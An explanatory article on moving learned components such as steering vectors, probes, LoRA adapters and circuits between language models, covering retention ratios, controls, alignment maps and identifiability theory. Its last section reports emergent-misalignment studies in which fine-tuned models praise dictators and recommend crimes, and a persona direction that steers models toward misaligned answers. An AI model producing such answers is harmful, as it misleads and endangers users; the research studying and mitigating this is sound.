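# Transferring learned behaviours between neural networks: steering vectors, adapters and circuits

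## What it means to move a component between networks

Transferring a learned behaviour between neural networks means taking the part of one network that produces the behaviour and putting it into another. For example, a researcher might find a list of numbers, or vector, that makes a language model answer English questions in French when added to the model's internal state as it runs. The researcher then adds the same vector to a second model and asks it an English question. The second model may answer in French, answer in English or produce nonsense. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment between a smaller and a larger Gemma-2 model in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, and the transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports a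 clearer failure, in which vectors tied to reasoning habits in one model did not reliably control another model of similar size.

The donor is the model a component comes from, and the recipient is the model it goes into. Finding a component takes examples, measurements and a search through the donor's layers, so it is appealing to do this work once and reuse the result. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to another model or setting.

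### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, which carry out the calculation in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called the activation or hidden state. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

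A standard layer has two parts. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time, transforms what it finds there. Both add their results to the existing list. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with a rescaling step left out:

hₗ′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = hₗ′ + MLP(hₗ′)

The activations after layer ℓ, written hₗ, are the initial encoding of the text plus everything that the layers up to ℓ have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. A vector added from outside joins the sum just as a layer's output would, and the later layers process it with the rest. The readout is the later computation that turns an activation into an effect on behaviour.

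Transfer can therefore fail in two ways. The recipient may represent French along different coordinates, so that the vector corresponds to something unrelated to language. Or the coordinates may match, but the recipient's readout may use the vector differently from the donor's.

### The components

The list of numbers in the French example is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour. The common way to compute one is the mean difference. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, start from n questions, each with one answer y⁺ that shows a trait and one answer y⁻ that does not. They record the activation a at a chosen layer for both answers and average the differences:

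v = (1/n) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

Steering replaces the activation h with h + λv while the model runs, where v is the steering vector. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the trait. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) takes the difference between activations on parallel examples in two languages. If activations had only two numbers, and the French texts averaged (4, 1) and the English ones (1, 2), the vector would be (3, −1). Subtracting cancels what the texts have in common but keeps anything that differs consistently between the two sets, wanted or not. Tan and colleagues therefore randomised whether the letter A or B marked the answer with the trait, because otherwise their vector might have encoded the letter.

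A probe is also a direction, but it measures the activation without changing it. Multiplying the activation by the probe's direction, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a concept is present.

Other components are changes to a model's weights. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small trained update to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A projects the layer's input onto eight directions and B adds to its output along eight directions, so an adapter is just as tied to its base model's coordinates as a steering vector is. A task vector is the entire change from fine-tuning (further training for some purpose),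 calculated as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the model it started from. Adding it to a third model is arithmetically possible only if that model's matrices have the same shapes.

A circuit is harder to move between networks. It is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that accounts for most of the performance on a task under a stated test. One example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is a pair of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) that together help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Researchers seldom move a circuit into another network, and more often look for the same circuit there.

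Much of the evidence for circuits comes from activation patching, in which a researcher replaces chosen activations in one run with those from another. For example, the two runs might use the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the information about the country. Patching between different models is itself a form of transfer.

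### Four relations between donor and recipient

How much a successful transfer tells anyone depends on how the two models are related.

Sometimes the recipient was fine-tuned from the donor, or both were fine-tuned from a common ancestor. Such networks started with the same weights, so each coordinate represents the same thing in both unless fine-tuning has changed it. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, treats the inherited coordinates as the default for these pairs. Copying the component unchanged is a reasonable first attempt, but its success is only weak evidence that networks in general learn similar representations.

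Copying a vector is more likely to mislead when the recipient has the same architecture but was trained separately. The copy runs without an error because the vectors have the same number of entries, but training doesn't force the two models to use the same coordinates. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one network can correspond to coordinate 203 of the other with its sign reversed, even though both compute exactly the same function. A failed copy is therefore weak evidence that the models represent French differently, since it may have failed only because nobody translated the vector into the recipient's coordinates.

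A component often cannot be copied directly into a network of a different size or architecture, because a list of 2,000 numbers cannot be added to a list of 4,000. The researcher then needs an alignment map, a function that converts the donor's activations into the recipient's coordinates. *PRISM* (2026), which moves vectors from smaller models to larger ones in the same family, gives both models the same harmless inputs, records the activations at one selected layer in each, and fits a linear map between the two sets. The researcher also has to choose which layers to match, since the recipient may have more layers than the donor, and the donor's layer 20 has no automatic counterpart.

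Finally, the donor and recipient may be the same model run on two different inputs. Tan and colleagues compute a vector under one prompt and apply it under another, for example one where the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) calls for the trait and the user asks for the opposite. Both runs use the same weights and coordinates, so if the vector stops working, mismatched coordinate systems cannot be the reason. The likely cause is the new context, where the trait may look different or the readout may respond differently to the vector.

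### The retention ratio and its controls

Success needs a standard, and the natural one is the native component, the equivalent built directly in the recipient. If a French vector computed inside the recipient hardly produces any French, nobody should expect more from an imported one. The retention ratio divides the effect of the transferred component by the effect of the native one, both counted from the untouched recipient:

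retention = (transferred − baseline) / (native − baseline)

Suppose the recipient shows a trait in 10% of its answers. Its native vector raises this to 60%, and the transferred vector raises it to 40%. Retention is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 30/50 = 0.60.

Versions of this ratio have several names. Sweeney calls it preservation and gives it as a percentage. Tan and colleagues' "relative steerability" applies the same idea to one model under two prompts, measuring effect as the slope of the response to λ. Researchers disagree somewhat about what a value of 1 means. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) appears to treat native vectors as an upper bound, whereas Sweeney treats them only as a reference, and one of his averages was 103.6%. His reading seems safer, since a native vector is itself estimated from a limited set of examples and the donor's may be less noisy. The ratio can also be negative, when the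 transferred vector pushes in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues clip their ratio to the range from 0 to 1 for plotting, which hides negative values and values above 1.

Retention is also unreliable when the native effect is small, because the ratio divides by it. If the native vector moves the trait only from 10% to 12% and the transferred one moves it to 13%, retention is 1.5, which is close to meaningless. Sweeney reports no ratio where the native effect falls below a fixed threshold. Reporting the raw rates with the ratio also helps. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) uses a related ratio to measure how much of a training gain steering can reproduce in the same model, and gives the three rates behind its figure of 40%: 0.467 for the base model, 0.584 with steering and 0.759 after training.

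None of this shows that the direction of the vector mattered, because adding any large vector disturbs a model and changes its behaviour. On a test with two options, for instance, a model that picks the trait 10% of the time will move towards 50% if the disturbance reduces it to guessing. The usual check is to add a random vector of the same length. Suppose this alone brings the trait to 25% in the example above. The random vector then produces half of the transferred vector's 30-point increase, and the control-adjusted figure is (40 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 15/35 = 0.43.

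Random vectors do have such effects in practice. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a story-writing model towards events that change the relations between characters. At the two highest strengths, their random direction lowered the share of such events by about 7 and 8 percentage points. Using the random direction as the baseline therefore increases the real vector's measured effect. At the lower of those two strengths, the share with the real vector was 17 points higher than with no steering and 24 points higher than with the random direction.

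A correction based on only one random vector is not very reliable. If a second draw had reached 15% in the worked example, using it would have given an adjusted figure of 25/45, or 0.56. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) draws five random vectors, matches each to the length of the steering vector and subtracts its effect. This subtraction still assumes that the general disturbance and the specific effect are additive, which may not hold.

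*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) recomputes its vectors after shuffling the labels on the examples, to test whether the procedure produces an effect without the concept. It also matches random directions by how much they disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts, which is a stricter standard than equal length. All of its controls had effects near zero, so random directions do not always have a substantial effect. An alignment map needs its own control, because it might send almost any vector into a region where the recipient model is easy to steer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fit a second map on shuffled pairs, so that a word in one model is paired with the wrong word in the other. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes vectors from the wrong layer or the wrong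 source among its controls, and counts an effect as specific only if every control achieves less than half of it.

### Same information, same effect, same mechanism

Even a well-controlled retention ratio measures only an effect. Writers on transfer often infer two other claims from it, but each needs its own evidence.

A successful move can mean that the recipient contains the same information as the original network, which probes can test. If a probe can tell from the recipient's activations whether the text is French, the information is there, but the recipient may not use it along the probe's direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a variable can be readable from the activations and still have no causal connection to the output. In one of their models, a Gemma, Jung and colleagues found that the activations predicted the type of the next event well,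 but steering along the probe's direction gave no usable control. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) finds that probes also transfer between models more reliably than steering directions do. A probe that still works in the recipient is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector will work there too.

The other claim is that the component works by the same mechanism in both networks. A vector might produce French by changing some internal record of the language in use, which later layers use, or it might just raise the scores of French words near the output. Counting French answers cannot show which of these is happening. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a likely example of this difference in vectors that make a model carry out a task. In Mistral the vectors rewrote the intermediate representations, while in Llama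 and Gemma, on some tasks, they left them almost unchanged and steered equally well. To support a claim about mechanism, a researcher has to trace the vector's effects through the recipient, for instance by patching the intermediate activations and checking whether the components that mattered in the donor have counterparts that matter in the recipient.

Comparing the raw numbers in two vectors will not show whether the mechanism transferred along with the effect, because a network's internal coordinates can change while its function stays the same. How much the difference between effect and mechanism matters depends on the purpose. The effect is enough for someone who only wants answers in French, but someone who has studied the donor's circuit and hopes to use it to predict the recipient's behaviour on an unfamiliar prompt needs the mechanism to match. Even a retention ratio of 1 would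 not establish that match.

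## What theory predicts about shared coordinates and shared function

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have incompatible internals. The simplest example involves neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections changes the weights but not the function. Each neuron still gets the same inputs and sends its output to the same places, but its position in the layer is different. If neuron 1 helps to produce French in the donor, and we swap it with neuron 2, then neuron 2 does that job in the altered copy. A layer of just ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and nothing in training makes separate runs arrive at the same one.

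Similarly, Murphy and Brostow describe a way to change the residual stream's coordinates without changing what the network does. Their method adjusts the weights that write to the stream so that every activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and multiplies the weights that read from the stream by M⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so each layer receives the same input as before.

Most current language models restrict M because they rescale the activation to a fixed length before each layer reads it, a step the equations in the previous section left out. Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. After the rescaling, M⁻¹ no longer restores the original. (1, 0) reaches the next layer half as long as before, and (0, 1) reaches it twice as long. Weights that corrected both would get (1, 1) wrong. Murphy and Brostow prove that under RMSNorm, a common form of this rescaling,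 M can only be a rotation or a reflection, possibly combined with the same scaling in every direction. From here on, "rotation" includes reflections, so the reordering and sign flips in Sweeney's example count as a rotation.

### A vector in a rotated network

The two-number activations from the previous section show what a rotation does to a steering vector. Subtracting the English average, (1, 2), from the French average, (4, 1), gave the vector (3, −1). Suppose the donor's score for French is the first number. Adding the vector to an average English activation changes it from (1, 2) to (4, 1), which raises the French score from 1 to 4.

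We can build a recipient by rotating the donor's activations by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and changing the later weights to match. In this network, French texts average (−1, 4), English texts average (−2, 1), and the French score is the second number. The recipient gives every text the same score as the donor does.

If a researcher copies (3, −1) into the recipient unchanged, the average English activation moves from (−2, 1) to (1, 0), and the French score falls from 1 to 0. Rotating the vector first gives (1, 3), which moves the activation to (−1, 4) and raises the score from 1 to 4, as in the donor. The rotated vector is also the one a researcher would get by computing it directly in the recipient. The retention ratio is therefore −1/3 for the copied vector and 1 for the rotated one.

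This explains how a direct copy can fail, but it doesn't show that translation will work between real models, because the recipient here is the donor in different coordinates. Two separately trained networks don't compute quite the same function, and each may have learned things that the other didn't. Expecting an alignment map to exist between them therefore requires a further argument, and there are at least three.

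### Linear identifiability

The only one of the three with a proof comes from Roeder and colleagues. It applies to models that choose among candidates in the following way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

In a language model, x is the text so far and f(x) is the activation just before the model computes its output scores. Each candidate next token y has a fixed list of numbers g(y), and the dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score. Dividing by the sum over all the candidates makes the probabilities add up to 1.

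The theorem is that if two such models have activations of the same width and assign identical probabilities to every token after every text, their final activations differ only by a linear map, so there is one invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for all x.

The proof is short. Consider the tokens "Paris" and "Rome". Dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x)·(g(Paris) − g(Rome)). Since the probabilities are the same in both models, so is this number. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one linear equation connecting f′(x) with f(x). With as many pairs as the activation has entries, and with difference vectors that point in independent directions, the equations fix f′(x) completely. If the columns of L and L′ are the difference vectors in the two models, then

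L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on the text, because the token vectors don't.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement for enough independent pairs the diversity condition. It is easy to meet in language models. For an activation with 4,096 entries, it requires at least 4,097 candidate tokens, and vocabularies are usually several times larger.

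The theorem assumes that the two models produce identical probabilities, which no two separately trained language models do. It puts no limit on how much their activations can differ when the probabilities are only close. Still, Roeder and colleagues report that trained models come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training, so the result seems to describe a real tendency. The two models must also choose among the same candidates, which rules out models with different tokenizers.

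The location matters even more for transfer. The theorem covers the activation just before the output scores, whereas researchers usually add steering vectors in the middle of the model. Because more than one circuit can carry out the same task, two networks could compute equivalent final activations in different ways, and their middle layers might then have no simple relation. The theorem predicts that a vector added at the very end should carry over by a linear map. That map may stretch some directions and shrink others, so a rotation might not be enough.

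### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly, but with less rigorous support, that networks with different architectures, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that more capable networks are closer to it. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are different shadows of the same events.

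One of their reasons is that fewer internal representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer options. Another is that larger networks have more capacity. If a best representation exists, two large networks can probably both express it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations.

Their measurements compare neighbours, so the networks don't need matching coordinates. For each input, they list the most similar inputs according to each of two networks' activations, then calculate how much the two lists overlap. Among 78 vision models, the lists overlapped more between models that did well on more tasks. To compare language models with vision models, they used Wikipedia images and their captions. The better language models' lists overlapped more with those of the vision models.

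A rotation leaves lengths and angles unchanged, so it has no effect on a comparison of this kind. Conversely, Murphy and Brostow note that if the dot products among a set of vectors are exactly the same in two networks, the two sets can differ only by a rotation. The strong form of the Platonic hypothesis therefore predicts that a rotation fitted on ordinary inputs will carry a steering vector from one capable model to another, even in the middle layers. However, overlapping neighbours are weaker evidence than equal dot products. Two networks could place the same inputs close together but arrange distant groups differently, in which case a single linear map might fit poorly.

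Critics mostly dispute the claim that representations are converging on a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations can't be converging on it. It also notes that the mathematical argument treats each sensor as a one-to-one record of the underlying events. Captions are not one-to-one, since thousands of different photographs fit "a dog on a beach". Huh and colleagues concede a related point with the example of touch, which conveys an object's shape but not its colour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations.

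A researcher who wants to move a steering vector between two models can ignore much of this dispute, because the models only need to converge on each other. Possible spurious agreement is a more serious concern. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) raises another, arguing that activations depend on the inputs as well as the network, so model capability alone is unlikely to explain alignment. If that is right, good agreement on Wikipedia captions is weak evidence of agreement on insults or legal contracts. An overall similarity score also averages over everything that varies between inputs. Politeness may be a tiny part of that variation, so two models could score well overall while representing politeness quite differently.

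Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) write in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* that theoretical guarantees of alignment under realistic assumptions are still lacking.

### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, state directly what a translated vector needs. If two models share a tokenizer and training data, they propose, then some layer of one is approximately a linear function of some layer of the other, plus a constant offset. With h for the donor's activation and k for the recipient's:

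k ≈ Mh + b

The argument assumes that both models learn a common set of features from the data, such as "this text is in French", and that each text activates the same features with the same strengths in both models. A model has limited room, so it keeps only a projection of the common feature space. The map from donor to recipient first reconstructs the common space as well as it can from the donor's activation, using a pseudo-inverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that doesn't have one). It then projects the result into the recipient's space.

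Whether a vector transfers depends on what each model keeps from the common space. Suppose that space has three coordinates, for French, politeness and rhyme, and that the donor keeps French and politeness while the recipient keeps French and rhyme. The map then sends (French, politeness) to (French, 0). A French vector transfers perfectly, a politeness vector becomes zero, and no donor vector can produce rhyme. The full equation k = Mh + b also fails on any text that rhymes. It would hold exactly only if the donor kept everything the recipient keeps, which is unlikely when the donor is small and the recipient is large. The more plausible prediction is therefore that some traits transfer and others don't.

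Bello and colleagues test whether models share features using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into a list of candidate features. They measured how well a linear map could turn the feature list for one layer of Gemma-2B into the list for one layer of Gemma-9B. The error was smaller than for random matrices. This is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that both lists have the features in the same order, and separate training gives no obvious reason to expect that. They also report that steering vectors kept their effects when transferred from smaller to larger models with such maps, which is more direct support.

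The text used to fit the map also matters, because text with no polite sentences gives little information about where to send a politeness direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted linear maps on neutral text between models from three different families, a harder case than the hypothesis covers. The maps explained 48–70% of the variation in the recipient's activations on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on texts about truthfulness or sentiment.

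### Two rules for carrying a direction

Steering vectors and probes need different transfer rules, even with a perfect alignment map. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* derives both rules, which Chen and colleagues had used earlier.

A steering vector v is a change in activation. When the donor's activation changes from h to h + v, the matching activation in the recipient changes from Mh + b to M(h + v) + b, a difference of Mv. The steering vector is therefore transferred by multiplying it by M, without adding the offset b. If the map is exact and v is a mean difference, Mv equals the recipient's mean difference on the same texts.

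A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h. The recipient's probe w′ should give the same score to the matching activation, so it must satisfy w′·Mh = w·h for every h. The left side equals (Mᵀw′)·h, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Hence Mᵀw′ = w, and

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w

This is the inverse transpose rule. The offset b adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change which texts score higher.

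Let M again be the matrix diag(2, 1/2), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1/2), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 2). The recipient's first coordinate is twice as large as the donor's, so the probe's weight on it must be half as large. Take two texts whose activations in the donor are (1, 0) and (0, 4). The donor's probe scores them 1 and 4. In the recipient their activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the correctly carried probe again scores them 1 and 4. A probe carried by the steering rule would be (2, 1/2), which would score them 4 and 1 and reverse their ranking.

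The two rules together preserve the effect of a steering vector on a probe. Adding (1, 1) in the donor raises the probe's score by 2, and adding (2, 1/2) in the recipient raises the carried probe's score by 1 + 1 = 2. Murphy and Brostow point out that, in general, only such dot products, between a change in the activation and a direction that reads it, are independent of the coordinates. The angle between two steering vectors depends on the coordinates. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the same map turns them into (2, 1/2) and (2, −1/2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.88.

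For a rotation, both rules give the same result because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so the 90-degree example needed only one rule. Rotations are often a fair approximation. When Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors between language models, a fitted rotation achieved most of the best linear map's performance. The linear map did better mainly because it could scale different axes by different amounts, as diag(2, 1/2) does.

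Choosing the wrong rule can make a transferred probe perform much worse. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes transferred into a Gemma model with the correct rule kept 86–91% of the native probe's above-chance performance, compared with −10% to 17% for probes transferred with the steering rule.

When the two models have different widths, M isn't square and has no inverse. The usual replacement is a second map in the opposite direction, which predicts the donor's activations from the recipient's:

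h ≈ Nk + c

Substituting this into the donor's score w·h gives (Nᵀw)·k plus a constant, so the carried probe is Nᵀw. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits N separately, by regression on the same neutral text. Chen and colleagues instead trained their two maps together so that each would undo the other.

The separate fit can differ from the pseudo-inverse. Say the donor has one number, a, and the recipient has two, where the first always equals a and the second equals a plus random noise. The forward map is M = (1, 1), and its pseudo-inverse estimates a by averaging the recipient's two numbers, noise included. A regression would use only the first number, so the carried probe would be more accurate.

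### Matching coordinates with a different readout

All of this concerns where the recipient's activation ends up. Whether its behaviour changes depends on the later layers. Let s(h) be the score that the model gives to some output, such as a French word, when the activation at the chosen layer is h. For a small push,

s(h + λv) ≈ s(h) + λ ∇s(h)·v

The gradient ∇s(h) gives the rate at which the score s changes with each coordinate of the activation h. To first order, adding a steering vector changes the score by the vector's dot product with the gradient. The gradient depends on the readout, meaning every later layer.

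Gradients, like probes, transform by the inverse transpose under a change of coordinates. If the recipient's later layers compute the same function as the donor's, apart from that change, the dot product of the gradient and the steering vector is the same in both models, and the vector works in the recipient. Fitting an alignment map to activations does not test whether the later layers meet this condition.

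In a variant of the two-number example, the recipient has the same activations as the donor, so the best alignment map leaves them unchanged. The donor's French score is the first number, and the recipient's is the first number plus three times the second. Adding (3, −1) now changes the recipient's score by 3 − 3 = 0. A probe that reads the first number still separates French from English texts, but the recipient's score does not change along the direction between them.

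In this case the native mean difference fails too, because it is the same vector. The retention ratio would have zero in its denominator, and a researcher would notice only that steering this recipient doesn't work. Retention can also be zero when a native vector works well. Suppose the two numbers in the activation are equal on all natural text, and the donor uses only the first while the recipient uses only the second. The models then have identical activations and outputs on all such text. Optimising a steering vector in the donor may give (1, 0), which does nothing in the recipient, where the native equivalent would be (0, 1). A mean difference would avoid this problem because its entries would be equal, so it would change both numbers. This is a reason to expect mean differences to transfer better than vectors that exploit quirks of one model's readout, though real networks may not be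 this simple.

Of the three arguments for shared coordinates, only linear identifiability constrains the readout much. If f′(x) = A f(x) and the probabilities match, then the differences between token vectors must follow the inverse transpose rule, as long as the activations vary in every direction. Both conditions for transfer therefore hold at the last layer. The Platonic and linear transferability hypotheses describe activations and don't constrain the later layers. Insulla and colleagues partly fill this gap. They join the first part of one model to the second part of another with a linear map, and prove that similarity between the two models' representations limits how much performance the combined network loses. Their proof for middle layers requires that small changes to the second part's input don't change its output too much. It also covers only activations that come from real inputs,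 and steering may push the recipient well outside that range.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether readouts agree in practice. For each of 1,456 words, they averaged gradients over many texts to find the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. They then compared the relative positions of these directions across 23 language models from five families. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, models from different families scored 0.50 on average at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Some of this agreement has little to do with what the later layers compute, since the words' output vectors alone score 0.64. But the increase from 0.64 to 0.78 suggests that training also gives the layers in between partly similar readouts.

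The same measurements include a real case in which activations match but readouts don't. Image models trained without labels have no built-in way to name what they see, so Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to several of them and compared them with language models. Their activations aligned with those of the language models, but their gradient directions didn't. The overlap between nearest neighbours was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for networks whose layers had random weights.

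### Why the effect changes with the input

The first-order formula uses the gradient at the current activation, so the gradient can differ between two prompts in the same model. Networks contain many units that stay off until their input passes a threshold. Suppose the French score is zero until the first number exceeds 2, and equals the first number minus 2 after that. At (1, 2) the gradient is zero. A push of 0.2 × (3, −1) brings the first number to 1.6, and the score stays at zero. At (3, 1) the same push raises the score from 1 to 1.6.

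The formula can also fail when steering is strong enough to cross a threshold that the gradient doesn't reflect. At (1, 2) in the example, it predicts no effect at any strength, but adding the whole vector takes the first number to 4 and the score to 2.

Measured effects would vary between prompts even if the gradient of the score never changed. Suppose a vector always raises the log-odds of answering in French by 1. If the model already answers a prompt in French 50% of the time, the vector raises that to 73%. It would raise 1% to 2.7%, and 99% to 99.6%. Someone who compares these percentages would conclude that the vector works on some prompts and barely works on others.

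Despite these problems, the first-order account is a decent guide on average. Murphy and Brostow pushed 19 language models along their own averaged gradient directions. The pushes were large, about as long as the activations themselves. In 18 of the models, steering at mid-depth made the target word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words they tried. Qwen3-8B managed only 52%, but reached 98.7% when they steered at a later layer. The formula also predicted the side effects on other words fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. These figures come from gradients averaged over many texts, so they are a weaker guide to how a vector will behave on any single prompt.

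## Copying activations and modules between models with a common ancestor

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model through post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on example dialogues. Post-training usually changes the weights only a little, so the new model keeps most of the base model's coordinates. In the previous section's notation, the alignment map between the two models is close to the identity (M ≈ I), so a researcher can copy a vector, an activation or a block of weights from one to the other without translating it. Reusing a LoRA adapter on an updated base model also relies on these shared coordinates.

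Pairs like this are useful for studying the readout. When a steering vector fails to transfer between a model and its descendant on the same prompts, the cause is more likely to be a change in the later layers than mismatched coordinates. But fine-tuning may have moved the coordinates at the point where the researcher intervened, or the copied component may never have produced the behaviour in the donor. Experiments with real models have run into both problems.

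### A direction that causes backtracking in only one of two relatives

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of an apparent change in readout. The researchers studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model breaks off one line of argument and tries another, often starting with the word "Wait". Their base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and their reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was fine-tuned from it.

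The reasoning model first wrote out its reasoning on 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences that backtracked. The steering vector is a mean difference:

v = mean(h shortly before backtracking) − mean(h over all the reasoning)

"Shortly before" means about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking starts, a window that usually includes the beginning of the previous sentence. Vectors from this window worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself. The model has not yet written "Wait", so these vectors are also less likely to encode just that word.

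Ward and colleagues got a vector from the base model by giving it the same finished texts and recording its activations at the same positions, at layer 10 of 32, where steering worked best. The base model wrote none of the reasoning in these texts.

Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas the similarity between two random vectors with 4,096 entries is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Some of this similarity is expected because both vectors came from the same text. Still, the results fit a simple explanation, that both models represent something along nearly the same direction but only the reasoning model's later layers turn it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning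 repurposed a representation that the base model already had.

They also checked whether the vector simply raises the score of the word "Wait" at the output. The base model's layer-10 vector had no significant positive dot product with the output vectors for "wait" and "but", so its effect must depend partly on the layers in between. Vectors from later layers did match those words but steered less well.

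The vector also had a larger effect than five alternatives, including the average activation, random noise, and vectors from sentences in which the model made deductions or set up the problem. However, random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" noticeably more often, in text that seemed to stay coherent. This model may be easy to push into backtracking, in which case part of the vector's effect does not depend on its direction.

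The main measure also has problems, because it detects backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o judged 63% of the flagged sentences to be backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest setting in that comparison. In their own reading, Ward and colleagues accepted about 83% of the flagged sentences.

A word count could also miss an effect in the base model, because increasing the log-odds of a very rare word barely changes how often it appears. If the model's chance of writing "Wait" at a given point were 1 in 100,000, adding 2.3 to the log-odds would raise it only to 1 in 10,000. Comparing log-probabilities in the two models would show whether the base model's readout doesn't respond or responds from a very low starting point.

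Even in the reasoning model, this direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active through much of the text, and backtracking sometimes happens without it. Steering also needed moderate strength to work, which led Ward and colleagues to suggest that the model combines several signals. They tested only one pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof.

### Separate fine-tunes with the same bad behaviour

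In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

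Training on different kinds of bad examples can produce similar broad behaviour, so it may change the model along the same direction. Nadaf compared three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and measured how each one's activations had shifted from the original model's. The three shifts scored 0.90 on an index of agreement (0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers), while matched random adapters scored 0.11. Nadaf also cites a 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction.

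Adding the medical model's direction to the financial model would be a stronger test than finding that their directions agree. Nadaf did measure whether training in one domain affected answers in the other, using the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Training on risky financial advice raised this margin on medical questions by 51 nats (units of natural log-probability), and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. It is unclear how much of this is specific to bad advice, because in a related experiment harmless data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, nearly as much as the 128.2 from bad data.

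Nadaf tested transfer more directly, using directions from the common ancestor. Nadaf took a response from the original model and fed it back twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped heavily across domains, at 0.513 compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

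When Nadaf added the persona subspace to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned but still coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. Nadaf also removed the subspace from a fine-tuned model as it generated answers, by subtracting the part of each activation that lay in the subspace. This cut misalignment by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace did not help. The ancestor's directions therefore still affect the descendant, but they seem to account for only part of its behaviour.

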